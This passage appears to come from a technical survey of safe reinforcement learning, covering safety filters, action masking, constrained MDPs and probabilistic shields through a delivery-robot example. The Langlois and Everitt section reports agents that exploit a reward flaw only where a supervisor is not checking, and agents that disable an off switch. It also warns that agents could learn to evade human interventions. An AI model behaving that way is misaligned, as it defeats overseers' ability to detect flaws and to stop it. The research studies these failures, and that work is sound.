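Projection loses information in a different way. When the barrier function limits the car's acceleration to 1.25 m/s², the filter changes proposals of 1.5 and 2 m/s² to 1.25, so the car moves identically and the agent earns the same reward for both. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. If the best acceleration is 0.5 m/s², an agent that proposes 2 can't tell from the reward that 1.9 would be closer.

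How the filter affects learning depends on where the designer puts it. Many algorithms train two networks together, a policy and a critic that estimates the value of actions. If the designer treats the filter as part of the environment, the critic learns values for the actions the policy proposes. A perfectly accurate critic would assign the same value to every proposed action from 1.25 upwards, so the policy would get no information about which way to improve in that range.

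The designer can instead build the filter into the policy as a final layer. The critic then sees only safe actions, and the policy's gradient passes through the filter Φ by the chain rule:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi(s)\; \nabla_a \Phi(s,a)\; \nabla_{\Phi}\, Q(s,\Phi)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters and J for the expected return. Above the limit, the car's filter always returns 1.25, so its derivative is zero, which makes the whole product zero. With several controls, the filter removes only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the edge of the safe set, though it can remove more at a corner.

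Both designs have the same best return in theory, but in practice the flat critic is a milder problem than the zero derivative. A real critic is never perfectly accurate, and its errors can give the policy a nonzero gradient to follow, whereas the zero derivative is always present. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two designs produce identical updates for algorithms that sample actions from a distribution and use a critic that values only states.

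Restoring the signal requires a cost that grows with the size of the correction. Markgraf and colleagues compared three ways to include it:

- With the filter in the environment, the designer subtracts w‖a − Φ(s,a)‖² from the reward, where w is a chosen weight. With w at 1, proposing 2 m/s² costs the car 0.56 and proposing 1.5 costs 0.06, so the agent again has a reason to lower its proposal.
- With the filter in the policy, the designer can add the same squared distance to the policy's training loss. This ignores the effect on later steps, and it can push a proposal to the edge of the safe set but no further.
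- A penalty critic, which Markgraf and colleagues introduced, is a second critic that predicts the total of future corrections. It can move the policy into the interior of the safe set.

They tested these on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table shows average returns for TD3, an algorithm whose policy gives one action per state. The result for each remedy uses the best of four values of w, so the table somewhat overstates how well the remedies work.

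| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With distance loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse than the other design on three of the four tasks when no remedy was used. Adding a remedy made it match or beat the other design, but training took roughly 3 to 12 times as long because the computer had to differentiate through the projection. The returns also varied widely between runs.

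The penalty in the environment takes little compute but is hard to tune. On the quadrotor, a weight of 2 cut the filter's corrections from 194 to 46 per episode and improved the return. In the building, a weight of 1 eliminated the corrections but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1. On the obstacle course, a weight of 2 produced more corrections than no penalty.

In principle, a penalty on corrections shouldn't reduce the reward of the best safe policy, because that policy can propose safe actions directly and never need correcting. For the robot, going slow and then fast still earns 9. During training, however, the agent's proposals are partly random, and some of those made near the edge of the safe set will cross it. The penalty therefore probably drives the agent away from the edge, which lowers its reward when the best route runs close to an obstacle.

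### Algorithms that adapt to overrides and algorithms that ignore them

Some learning algorithms don't take the filter into account even after unlimited training. Langlois and Everitt study this in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), using a modified-action Markov decision process. It adds to the usual model the probability P_A(a | π, s) that the machine carries out action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. This can represent the effect of a mask, a filter, a human supervisor or a damaged motor.

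In this model the agent records the action that the machine carried out. What it learns then depends on which next action the algorithm uses in its updates:

- Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the filter would allow it. It converges to the best policy for a world with no overrides, provided that the machine carries out every action in every state often enough.
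- Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, uses a single next action instead of the maximum. If the software draws that action from the agent's own policy, a version known as virtual Sarsa, the agent also ignores overrides.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that the machine really carried out. It takes future overrides into account but ignores the one that may happen now.
- Evolution strategies compare the total rewards of whole policies, so they adapt to overrides completely.

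Suppose the robot's filter sometimes fails to act, so the agent learns through Q-learning that going fast at the Ledge earns 12. From then on, the agent will propose going fast there, because the safe route is worth only 9. If the filter replaces that action with waiting, the robot will mostly stand still until the filter fails again.

Langlois and Everitt show with a small test that adapting to overrides can be worse than ignoring them. An agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and in reality. In either place it can complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward function, which gives 1 more reward than completing the task. The reward is 2 higher in reality than in simulation. When the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation and, if the policy exploits the flaw there, forces the agent to abort with a penalty of 3.

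| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality | exploits | exploits, but the supervisor aborts |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | exploits, but the supervisor aborts |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | exploits, but the supervisor would abort |
| Evolution strategies | reality | completes the task | exploits |

Each algorithm gave these results in all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies earned the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable here, although they earn less, because their behaviour makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

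Each of four algorithms did well in only one of two further tests. In the first test, the agent can disable an off switch that might interrupt it. In the second, it can drink whisky, which earns a small reward but makes its later actions partly random. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Those trained with empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

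The designer can choose how the agent treats each kind of override. If Q-learning records the action the agent proposed instead of the one carried out, the override becomes part of the environment, and the agent learns to take it into account. This works as long as the override depends only on the state and the action the agent proposes. A supervisor who inspects the whole policy, as in the simulation test, doesn't meet this condition.

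An agent should usually adapt to a permanent, correct safety filter, since trying blocked actions wastes time. But if a human steps in to stop misbehaviour, adaptation is usually undesirable because the agent could learn to evade the interventions.

### Mask or penalty

In experiments, masking an action that is plainly unavailable or unsafe worked better than penalising it. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game in which the number of invalid commands grows with the map. A random choice picks a usable unit one time in eight on a 4-by-4 map, but only about one time in 300 on a 24-by-24 map. Agents trained with a mask earned the full score of 40 on every map, while those penalised for invalid commands earned 40 on the smallest map at the best setting and never more than 1 on the larger ones.

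The results also depended on the size of the penalty for invalid commands. At −0.01 the agents solved the smallest map, but at −1 they issued almost no invalid commands and harvested nothing.

*VAM* (2026), a study of masks in chess, shows how masking and penalties are related. When the agent picks a move outside the mask, the run ends and the agent receives a fixed penalty. As the penalty grows without limit, the best policy gives such moves zero probability, as a mask does. This equivalence holds only for the best policy, and a heavily penalised agent can end up far from it, as the harvesting agents did.

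A penalty is still useful alongside a filter, because it lets the agent learn that its proposed action was corrected. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained controllers for a small drone and got the best results by penalising the squared size of each correction, as in the formula above. A constant penalty is the same whether the filter changes the action slightly or a lot.

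### Which action to store

After an override, the action stored for training could be the one the agent proposed or the one the machine carried out, and the right choice depends on the algorithm. On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation, can learn only from choices made by the current policy. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that these algorithms must store the proposed action, together with the reward and next state produced by the action carried out. Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning and soft actor-critic, can learn from other controllers' choices, so they can store either action.

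Storing the action carried out treats the filter as an expert to imitate, but it doesn't update the estimates for blocked actions. Suppose the robot's estimate for going fast at the Ledge starts at 20, and the filter replaces that action with waiting. The robot proposes going fast, waits, and updates its estimate for waiting towards 0.9 × 20, or 18. The estimate for going fast stays at 20, so the robot waits forever except when it explores. If the software stores the proposal instead, the estimate for going fast drops step by step to 8.1, and going slow, at 9, becomes the best choice.

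The designer can also keep storing the action carried out and take the maximum only over safe actions, but this requires the full list of safe actions at every update.

Neither method teaches the robot that going fast at the Ledge would wreck it. Training on the stored proposals even teaches it that going fast there is nearly as good as going slow, which is true only while the filter is on.

No filter can keep the robot safe if a training episode also starts it on the Ramp, so the choice of starting state matters. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues draw starting states at random and keep only those from which their filter can find a safe plan. This prevents violations during training and avoids spending time on episodes that the filter can't keep safe.

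### Keeping the filter on after training

It is hard to predict whether an agent can manage without its filter. For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents with different filters and reward schemes and tested each with and without its filter. They concluded that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence on it. On-policy algorithms gained more from filtered training than off-policy ones. Agents learned most easily with filters that switched to a backup controller at the edge of a precomputed safe set, which agrees with Krasowski and colleagues' good average results for replacement.

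Hamilton and colleagues also reran published comparisons of filtered and unfiltered agents. They found that some had given the unfiltered agents a harder task, for example by making them learn to recover from crashes. Under equal conditions, almost all of the filtered agents' reported advantages disappeared.

An agent trained with a mask doesn't always depend on it completely. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from their trained harvesters, the average score fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest, whereas the Craftax agents lost all their performance. One likely reason for the difference is that the harvesters' mask covered only two of the eight parts of each command, so the agents had to learn the other six themselves.

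A designer can remove the shield gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found that when the shield was removed suddenly, agents had come to rely on it too heavily. The paper instead applies the shield with some probability and lowers that probability over time, so that the agent begins to take actions the shield would have blocked and receives the negative rewards for them. This suits a simulator, or a shield so cautious that breaking its rules is undesirable but not dangerous. On a real machine, it means accepting some of the failures the shield was meant to prevent.

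If a failure would be serious, the safer plan is to train with the filter and leave it on, as *Turning Safety into Competence* does for its robots. The agent's dependence on the filter then does no harm while the filter works, but the machine can't operate safely without the filter's sensors and computer, so the designer should also test what the trained agent does when the filter fails.

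## Setting restrictions when some risk is accepted

The safe action sets computed earlier rule out any action with even a one-in-a-million chance of wrecking the delivery robot. Outside a simple model, this rule can forbid almost every action. If the ledge could crumble, so that every action at the Ledge carried such a risk, including waiting, no policy starting there would meet the requirement.

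A designer can instead accept a small probability of failure. This makes the restriction harder to write down, because whether the agent may take a risk now depends on the risks it takes at other times and in other states.

### Limiting the expected cost

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. If c_t is the cost of any unwanted event at step t, γ_c the discount factor for costs and d the limit, the agent has to solve

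$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma_c^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Suppose a move into Failure has a cost of 1 and every other move has a cost of 0. If the designer doesn't discount costs (γ_c = 1), C(π) is the probability that a run ends in failure, and d is the risk budget. With discounting, C(π) can be much lower than that probability. For example, if γ_c is 0.9, a robot that waits at the Ledge for 16 steps and then drives off it has an expected cost of 0.9^16, or about 0.19. It would satisfy a limit of 0.2 even though it fails on every run.

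With an undiscounted budget of 0.2, at most one run in five may end in a wreck. A run that ends in a wreck earns at most 12 and any other run at most 9, so the best possible average is

$$0.2 \times 12 + 0.8 \times 9 = 9.6$$

The robot achieves this by going fast at the Ledge one time in five. The rest of the time, it goes slow at the Ledge and fast at the Crossing. The best policy is random because a robot that always does the same thing either fails every time or earns at most 9.

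Such a constraint limits how often the agent takes the dangerous action instead of blocking it. Out of 100 robots, about 20 drive off the ledge, each earning 3 more reward than it would have on the safe route. That may be tolerable if a failure means a dropped parcel, but not if it means an injured bystander.

The designer also cannot control where the agent uses the allowed risk. If the designer allows a failure probability of 0.2 because the ledge might crumble, the robot will use nearly all of it on early deliveries. A limit close to the unavoidable risk leaves less room for this.

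### The multiplier as a price

Most algorithms for constrained problems turn the limit into a price. They use the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big)$$

where the multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price of one unit of cost. If the robot goes fast at the Ledge with probability q and otherwise takes the safe route, this becomes

$$L = 9 + 3q - \lambda\,(q - 0.2)$$

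The robot does best by always going fast if the multiplier is below 3, and by never going fast if it is above 3. The right multiplier is therefore 3, which is also the failure penalty above which the robot chose the safe route in the section on global bans. The multiplier is also the rate at which the return rises as the budget loosens, so each extra percentage point of allowed failure probability adds 0.03 to the return.

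At a price of exactly 3, every value of q is equally good, so the price alone doesn't tell the robot to go fast one time in five. This causes trouble in training. A typical algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(C(\pi) - d)\}$$

where α is a step size. Suppose α is 0.5 and λ is 2.95. The robot always goes fast, which exceeds the budget by 0.8, so λ jumps to 3.35. The robot now always goes slow, and λ falls by 0.1 per update until it is back at 2.95 and the cycle restarts. Over the five updates of a cycle the failure rate averages exactly 0.2, but the policy at any given moment either wrecks the robot every time or doesn't use the budget at all. Real algorithms change the policy more gradually, which softens the swings without removing them.

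### One multiplier or one for each state

A single limit on the expected cost applies to the average over all starting states. Suppose four runs in five start at the Crossing and one in five at the Ledge. Under a limit of 0.2, the robot can go fast at the Ledge every time. Every run from the Ledge then ends in a wreck, but the overall failure probability is exactly 0.2, which meets the limit.

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, objected to expectation-based limits for this reason. Their method applies the limit separately to every starting state from which some policy can meet it. Each state then needs its own multiplier λ(s), which a neural network supplies. With v(s) as the expected return from s and v_C(s) as the expected cost, the Lagrangian is

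$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,v(s) - \lambda(s)\,(v_C(s) - d)\,\big]$$

The multipliers show where the limit matters. If runs could start in any of the robot's three states and the budget were 0.2, they would behave as follows:

| Starting state | Failure probability under the best policy | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 0, below the limit | 0 |
| Ledge | 0.2, at the limit | 3 |
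| Ramp | 1, whatever the robot does | grows without bound |

At the Ramp, the cost exceeds the limit by 0.8 at every update, so the multiplier keeps rising. In practice, Ma and colleagues set a threshold above which they treat a multiplier as infinite and the state as one that no policy can make safe. Their example is a car that brakes at up to 5 m/s² for an obstacle, like the one in the section on computing safe actions. A limit on the average cost poorly identified which speeds and distances were safe.

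Ma and colleagues report fewer violations and higher average rewards than earlier methods. They also state a theorem that the state-wise version earns at least as much reward as the averaged one. But they prove that, if every starting state can meet the limit, a policy that meets it from each of them also meets it on average. The averaged problem therefore allows every policy that the state-wise problem allows, so its best reward is at least as high, and the theorem can be true only when the two rewards are equal.

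With the mixture of starts above, the robot earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.4 under the averaged limit and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9.6 = 9.92 under the state-wise limit. Any reward advantage for the state-wise limit therefore has to come from better training.

Training is also the method's weak point. Zhang, Yang and colleagues explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a network of multipliers oscillates more than a single multiplier. When an update raises the multiplier in a hazardous state, the network tends to raise it in nearby safe states too. A change in the policy also changes the states in the training data, so the network can lose a penalty that the agent still needs.

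Zhang and colleagues make two changes. The first adds a quadratic penalty with weight ρ to the Lagrangian. For the robot, the quantity to maximise near the limit becomes

$$9 + 3q - \lambda\,(q-0.2) - \frac{\rho}{2}\,(q-0.2)^2$$

which is largest at q = 0.2 + (3 − λ)/ρ. With λ at 2.95 and ρ at 5, the robot goes fast 21 per cent of the time instead of always. The second change concerns the update. Zhang and colleagues calculate a target for each sampled state,

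$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\{\lambda(s) + \rho\,(v_C(s) - d),\ 0\}$$

and train the network to reproduce these targets by ordinary regression. For the robot, the target is 2.95 + 5 × 0.01, which is exactly 3.

Real tasks are harder because the algorithm has to estimate the costs. Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that any policy the training converges to is optimal. The proof assumes that the return is concave in the policy and the cost is convex. Neural-network policies generally don't meet this assumption, so the proof doesn't guarantee much about a particular training run.

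The experiments are more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues trained agents on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, such as driving to a goal around obstacles, with five runs per task and a tolerated state-wise cost of 0.1. Averaged over the tasks, their method had the best combination of high return and low cost. Both a single multiplier and a version of Ma and colleagues' multiplier network oscillated. Two established ways of steadying a single multiplier helped but often lowered the return. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the regression in their method with the usual gradient update, the oscillations grew again.

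The learned multipliers also made physical sense. They rose around each obstacle at higher speeds, when the agent needs more room to brake. The older network assigned a high multiplier almost everywhere at high speed.

All these methods raise the penalty only after the estimated cost has exceeded the limit, so they can't keep an agent within that limit during training. A shield can keep the agent within it because it intervenes before the failure.

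### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

When the risk budget is zero, one shield allows everything that any safe shield allows. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that this does not hold in general for any budget strictly between 0 and 1. In some problems, no shield can keep every policy within the budget without changing some policy that was already within it.

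A small example is enough for the proof. Suppose a lift takes the robot to a left or right ledge with equal probability. Each is like the original Ledge, where going fast wrecks the robot and going slow leads to the safe route. The budget is 0.5.

| On the left ledge | On the right ledge | Probability of failure | Within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | slow | 0 | yes |
| fast | slow | 0.5 | yes |
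| slow | fast | 0.5 | yes |
| fast | fast | 1 | no |

Suppose the robot arrives at the left ledge and proposes to go fast. The shield has a record of this run but no information about what the robot would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with a robot that goes fast only on the left, which is within the budget. If it allows the action, it has to block going fast on the right, because otherwise a robot that goes fast on both ledges would fail every time. It then interferes with a robot that goes fast only on the right, which is also within the budget.

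To extend the proof to other budgets, Heck and colleagues add a chance event at the start. For a budget of 0.2, for example, one run in ten could fail immediately, seven in ten could end safely and two in ten could reach the lift. The total failure probability is then at most 0.2 exactly when the failure probability from the lift is at most 0.5.

If the risk budget is zero, the conflict can't arise, because going fast on either ledge is unacceptable whatever the robot does on the other. It also wouldn't arise for a supervisor who could inspect the whole policy, as in Langlois and Everitt's test.

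### Permission that depends on history

Even with a single ledge, a shield can't enforce a risk budget from the current state alone. Suppose it lets the robot go fast at the Ledge with probability up to 0.2 on each visit, and the robot uses the full allowance and otherwise waits. Whenever it waits, it is at the Ledge again one step later and can take the same risk again. Its failure probability is 0.36 after two visits and 0.89 after ten, and it approaches 1.

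To stay within the budget, the shield has to account for the first gamble and block the later ones. It needs a record of the probabilities with which the robot chose its actions, because a robot that survives a one-in-five gamble has still used up its budget.

A common type of probabilistic shield lacks this memory. It compares the lowest failure probability the agent can achieve after a proposed action with the lowest it can achieve from the current state, and blocks the action if the increase is above a threshold. This limits the added risk at each step but not the total added over many steps.

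Heck and colleagues' optimistic shield keeps a running total instead. Let V_min(s) be the lowest achievable failure probability from state s, and Q_min(s, p) the lowest achievable after the agent has chosen its action there with probabilities p. The total after t steps is

$$\text{risk} = \sum_{k=0}^{t} \Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,p_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\big)$$

where Pr(h_k) is the probability of the history up to step k, given the agent's choices. The shield allows a choice as long as the total stays within the budget minus V_min of the starting state. After that, it allows only the actions that keep the failure probability as low as possible. For the robot that keeps waiting, the first gamble adds 0.2 and uses up the budget. A second would add 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, so the shield blocks it.

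This calculation assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible on every path it didn't take. With the two ledges, going fast on either one adds 0.5, which is within the budget. The shield therefore allows both, and a robot that always goes fast fails every time. The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that is within the budget, but it also allows some policies that exceed it.

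The pessimistic shield makes the opposite assumption. It measures how much safer the agent has been than the most dangerous policy possible, and allows extra risk only once this margin is large enough to guarantee that the total stays within the budget, whatever happens elsewhere. As a result, it blocks many actions. At the original Ledge, it would block even a single one-in-five gamble, because its calculation assumes that a robot that goes slow will then let the train hit it.

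Saturated shields lie between the two. A saturated shield keeps every policy it allows within the risk budget, and allowing any further policy would break that guarantee. With the two ledges, one saturated shield allows going fast only on the left, another only on the right, and a third up to 30 per cent of the time on the left and up to 70 per cent on the right. Heck and colleagues prove that at least one saturated shield always exists. Usually there are many, and none is more permissive than all the others, so the designer has to decide which safe policies to give up.

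One way to decide which actions to allow is to favour those the agent actually chooses. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of the agent's choices. They add each choice if even the most dangerous policy allowed by the enlarged shield would stay within the risk budget. The result depends on the order of the log, since early additions can leave too little of the budget for later ones. As the log grows, the shield approaches a saturated one.

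An online version builds the shield while the agent runs, but updates it only between runs, because updating it during a run would break the guarantee. If a run reached the left or right ledge, the update would allow going fast on that ledge. Both runs would start from the same shield, so a robot that goes fast on both ledges would again fail every time.

### Testing the shields

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four simulated tasks: a slippery corridor with a pit, a battery-powered device that has to serve requests, and a small and a large version of a drone delivery problem. Each task had a greedy agent trained only for reward, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that acted at random.

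The table gives selected results for a budget of 0.2. Each shield's cell shows the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed, and then the probability of failure. The "classical" shield allows only the safest actions, and Heck and colleagues built the "offline" shield from a log of a million steps.

| Task and agent | Failure without a shield | Classical | Threshold | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
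| Corridor, greedy | 0.125 | 2.0%, 0 | 73.5%, 0.125 | 96.8%, 0.125 |
| Battery, greedy | 0.479 | 77.1%, 0 | 100%, 0.479 | 90.8%, 0.097 |
| Small drone, greedy | 0.240 | 20.7%, 0 | 100%, 0.240 | 65.6%, 0.200 |
| Small drone, timid | 0.014 | 55.4%, 0 | 100%, 0.014 | 85.5%, 0.011 |
| Small drone, random | 0.962 | 72.2%, 0 | 83.9%, 0.052 | 72.2%, 0 |
| Large drone, greedy | 0.912 | 16.0%, 0 | 91.5%, 0.139 | 74.3%, 0.200 |

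In the corridor, the classical shield allowed 2 per cent of the greedy agent's choices and the offline shield allowed 97 per cent. The result shows how much a demand for zero risk can block, but it was an easy test for the offline shield because the agent's failure probability was already within the budget without any blocking. With a budget of 0.1, the offline shield had to intervene. It allowed 20 per cent of the choices and kept the failure probability at 0.1, while the classical and threshold shields each allowed only 2 per cent.

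The threshold shield exceeded the limit in the second and third rows. On the battery task, it allowed every action the greedy agent proposed, even with a budget of 0.01, and the agent failed 48 per cent of the time.

In the last three rows, the threshold shield stayed within the budget and was more permissive than the offline shield. Neither result was guaranteed, and a designer could have found out only by checking each agent. With the random drone agent, the offline shield was no more permissive than the classical one. A random agent seldom repeats a history, so a log of old runs probably covers few of the choices it makes in new ones. A variant that ignores the history did better with this agent, allowing 81 per cent of choices at a failure probability of 0.027. But with the greedy agent on the same task, the variant allowed only 24 per cent, while the offline shield allowed 66 per cent.

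The online shield was usually only slightly less permissive than the offline one. The pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly the same actions as the classical one. With the optimistic shield, the random agent in the corridor failed 73 per cent of the time under a budget of 0.2. In the main speed tests, every shield handled at least 700 choices a second. All the shields rely on a complete and correct model of the task.

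### Making the remaining budget part of the state

A shield that depends on the agent's whole history takes a lot of data to build. The history matters only because it determines how much risk the agent may still take, and a designer can store that as a single number. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) replaces each state s with a pair (s, q), where q is the highest probability of failure the agent is still allowed from s.

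When the agent acts, it also has to assign a risk level q′(s′) to every state that might come next. Let β(s′) be the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from s′. The levels must satisfy

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s,q) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q'(s') \le q, \qquad \beta(s') \le q'(s') \le 1$$

The average risk level after a step can't exceed the level before it, and the agent can't assign a state less risk than the minimum achievable there. A failure state always has level 1.

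These rules are enough to enforce the budget. The level starts at the budget, and its average never rises. A run that has failed has level 1, and no run has a level below 0, so the share of failed runs can't exceed the average level.

For the robot at the Ledge with a level of 0.2, going fast with probability x and otherwise going slow requires

$$x \times 1 + (1-x)\,q'(\text{Crossing}) \le 0.2$$

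The lowest possible level at the Crossing is 0, so x can be at most 0.2, which gives the return of 9.6. If the robot takes the same gamble but otherwise waits, it returns to the Ledge with a level of 0 and can't go fast there again. If it waits without gambling, it keeps its level of 0.2.

The restriction again depends only on the state, but the state now includes the budget. The robot may never go fast at (Ledge, 0), may go fast one time in five at (Ledge, 0.2), and may go fast every time at (Ledge, 1).

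The two ledges show how this gets round the impossibility theorem. Before the lift moves, the robot has a level of 0.5 and must choose levels for both ledges that satisfy

$$0.5\,q'(\text{left}) + 0.5\,q'(\text{right}) \le 0.5$$

The agent can choose 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5. This choice commits it to a limit on the ledge it won't visit, information that Heck and colleagues' shields don't have.

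Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that chooses its action and levels from the pair (s, q) under these rules stays within the budget, including during training. With exact values of β, the best of them earns as much as the best policy within the budget in the original problem, even if that policy uses memory. The result has several conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
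- The designer knows the transition probabilities that affect safety. The agent can learn the rewards and everything else.
- The budget is at least as large as β in the starting state.

In practice, the designer has to approximate β, and the approximation must never be too low, because the agent could then commit to a lower risk than it can achieve. The usual iterative method approaches β from below, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use interval iteration, which bounds β from both sides, and take the upper bound. As this bound tightens, the best return approaches the optimum, provided some policy has a failure probability strictly below the budget.

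This makes learning harder, because the agent has to choose a level for every possible next state as well as an action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained agents on a media-streaming buffer, four grid worlds and a version of Pac-Man with over 100,000 safety-relevant states, with budgets between 0.001 and 0.05. The shielded agents stayed within the budget throughout. They usually learned slightly more slowly than unrestricted agents, and much more slowly when the direct route to the goal ran close to lava.

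Two algorithms for constrained problems, one of them based on multipliers, learned to stay within the limit but earned far less reward. Training lasted only 25,000 to 500,000 steps, so they might have caught up with more training, as constrained policy optimization did on one task in Oh and colleagues' experiments.

### Budgets without a model

Many designers don't know the transition probabilities. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) keeps the budget in the state but replaces the exact β with a learned estimate. Its method, ProSh, limits the expected discounted cost. A neural network, the cost critic, estimates Q_b(s, a), the lowest expected cost the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s.

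At each step, the agent proposes probabilities for its actions and a budget y_a for each one. The shield first raises any y_a that is below the critic's estimate. It then mixes in the action a_b that the critic rates as safest, with a probability μ just large enough to satisfy

$$\gamma_c\Big[(1-\mu)\sum_a \pi(a \mid s,x)\,y_a + \mu\,Q_b(s,a_b)\Big] \le x$$

where x is the remaining budget. Suppose the robot has a budget of 0.2, costs are undiscounted and it proposes going fast at the Ledge half the time. Going fast needs a budget of 1 and going slow needs 0, so the proposal would use 0.5. With μ at 0.6 and going slow as the safest action, the robot goes fast 20 per cent of the time. If the agent's proposal already fits the budget, μ is 0 and the shield changes nothing. If the budget is too small even for the safest action, the shield uses that action anyway.

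Older methods that subtract each run's actual costs from its budget can't find this policy. They would forbid the gamble altogether, because a single wreck has a cost of 1, which is more than the budget of 0.2.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the critic is. If its largest error is Δ and the starting budget x₀ is at least as large as the critic's lowest estimate there, the expected cost of a shielded policy is at most

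$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}$$

With a cost discount factor of 0.99 and an error of only 0.01, the second term is 2, or ten times the robot's budget. Early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate, the bound therefore allows far more cost than the designer asked for. The designer can compensate by starting with a smaller budget.

The optimality proof for ProSh covers only deterministic environments. When the next state is random, ProSh divides the risk budget among the possible next states by a fixed formula, whereas the model-based method lets the agent choose the division. The left and right ledges have the same lowest cost, so ProSh would give them the same budget. Even if an early delivery from the right ledge earned much more than one from the left, the robot couldn't reserve the whole budget for the right ledge.

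The ProSh experiments covered six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three runs each and cost limits of 5 or 10. ProSh stayed within the limit throughout training on the two running tasks, and after the first few steps on the two circle-driving tasks. On the two harder tasks, which involved reaching a goal among hazards, its average cost stayed below the limit, but the variation between runs extended above it. Constrained policy optimization earned more reward than ProSh on these two tasks but exceeded the limit even late in training. A method that tracks each run's actual costs was safe on both but earned almost no reward, although it was also safe on one of the running tasks and earned more than ProSh there.

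## Restricting actions when the state or the model is uncertain

All the filters described so far are given the agent's current state, and most are also given the possible effects of each action there. In practice, two states may look the same to a camera, and the designer may not know how often a wheel slips. The filter then has to allow for several possible situations, and an action that is safe in one may be fatal in another.

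### When two states look alike

Suppose the delivery robot's camera shows the same picture at the Ledge and at the Crossing. The safe actions are {wait, slow} at the Ledge and {fast} at the Crossing. A filter that uses only the current picture has to allow the same actions in both places, and any action it allows is unsafe in one of them. If the robot starts at the Ledge, the filter can protect it only by allowing nothing but waiting, which gives a return of 0.

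Remembering the last move solves the problem, because a robot that started at the Ledge and has only waited is still there, while one that has just gone slow is at the Crossing. The filter can then apply the right set in each place, and the best safe return is 9 again.

Often the history leaves several states possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* therefore keeps track of the set B of all states the agent could be in. After action a and observation z, the new set is

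$$B' = \{\, s' : O(z \mid s') > 0 \ \text{and}\ P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \ \text{for some } s \in B \,\}$$

where O(z | s′) is the probability of observing z in state s′. The shield comes from a backward calculation over these sets instead of over single states. It allows an action only if the agent can still avoid failure from every set that could result.

Checking that an action is safe in each possible state is not enough. Suppose the robot's wheels sometimes spin, so that going slow either takes it to the Crossing or leaves it at the Ledge. Both outcomes are harmless, but the robot can't tell which one happened, and no action is safe in both places. The set {Ledge, Crossing} is therefore a dead end, although neither state is one by itself. The shield blocks going slow, and the robot has to wait at the Ledge. Checking its position after the move would take too long, because the train hits a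 robot that pauses at the Crossing. If the robot could detect a beacon beside the rails on arrival, the delivery would be safe again.

Some tasks do give the agent time to look. In one of the paper's test tasks, the agent has to reach an exit while a faster robot hunts it. The agent can scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point the shield blocked two of the possible moves, and the agent scanned. The scan reduced the number of places the other robot could be.

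The shield needs a list of the possible moves and observations but not their probabilities. If the only requirement is to avoid failure, the list may include moves that never happen, but it must include every move that does. The main difficulty is the number of sets, since n states have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. Even so, computing the shield took only a few minutes for each of six grid tasks. An unshielded agent broke the safety rules in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while a shielded agent never broke them. Telling the agent which states were possible, without blocking any actions, helped it learn but did not make it safe. Later work such as *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) assembles the shield from smaller parts.

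### When the filter misreads the state

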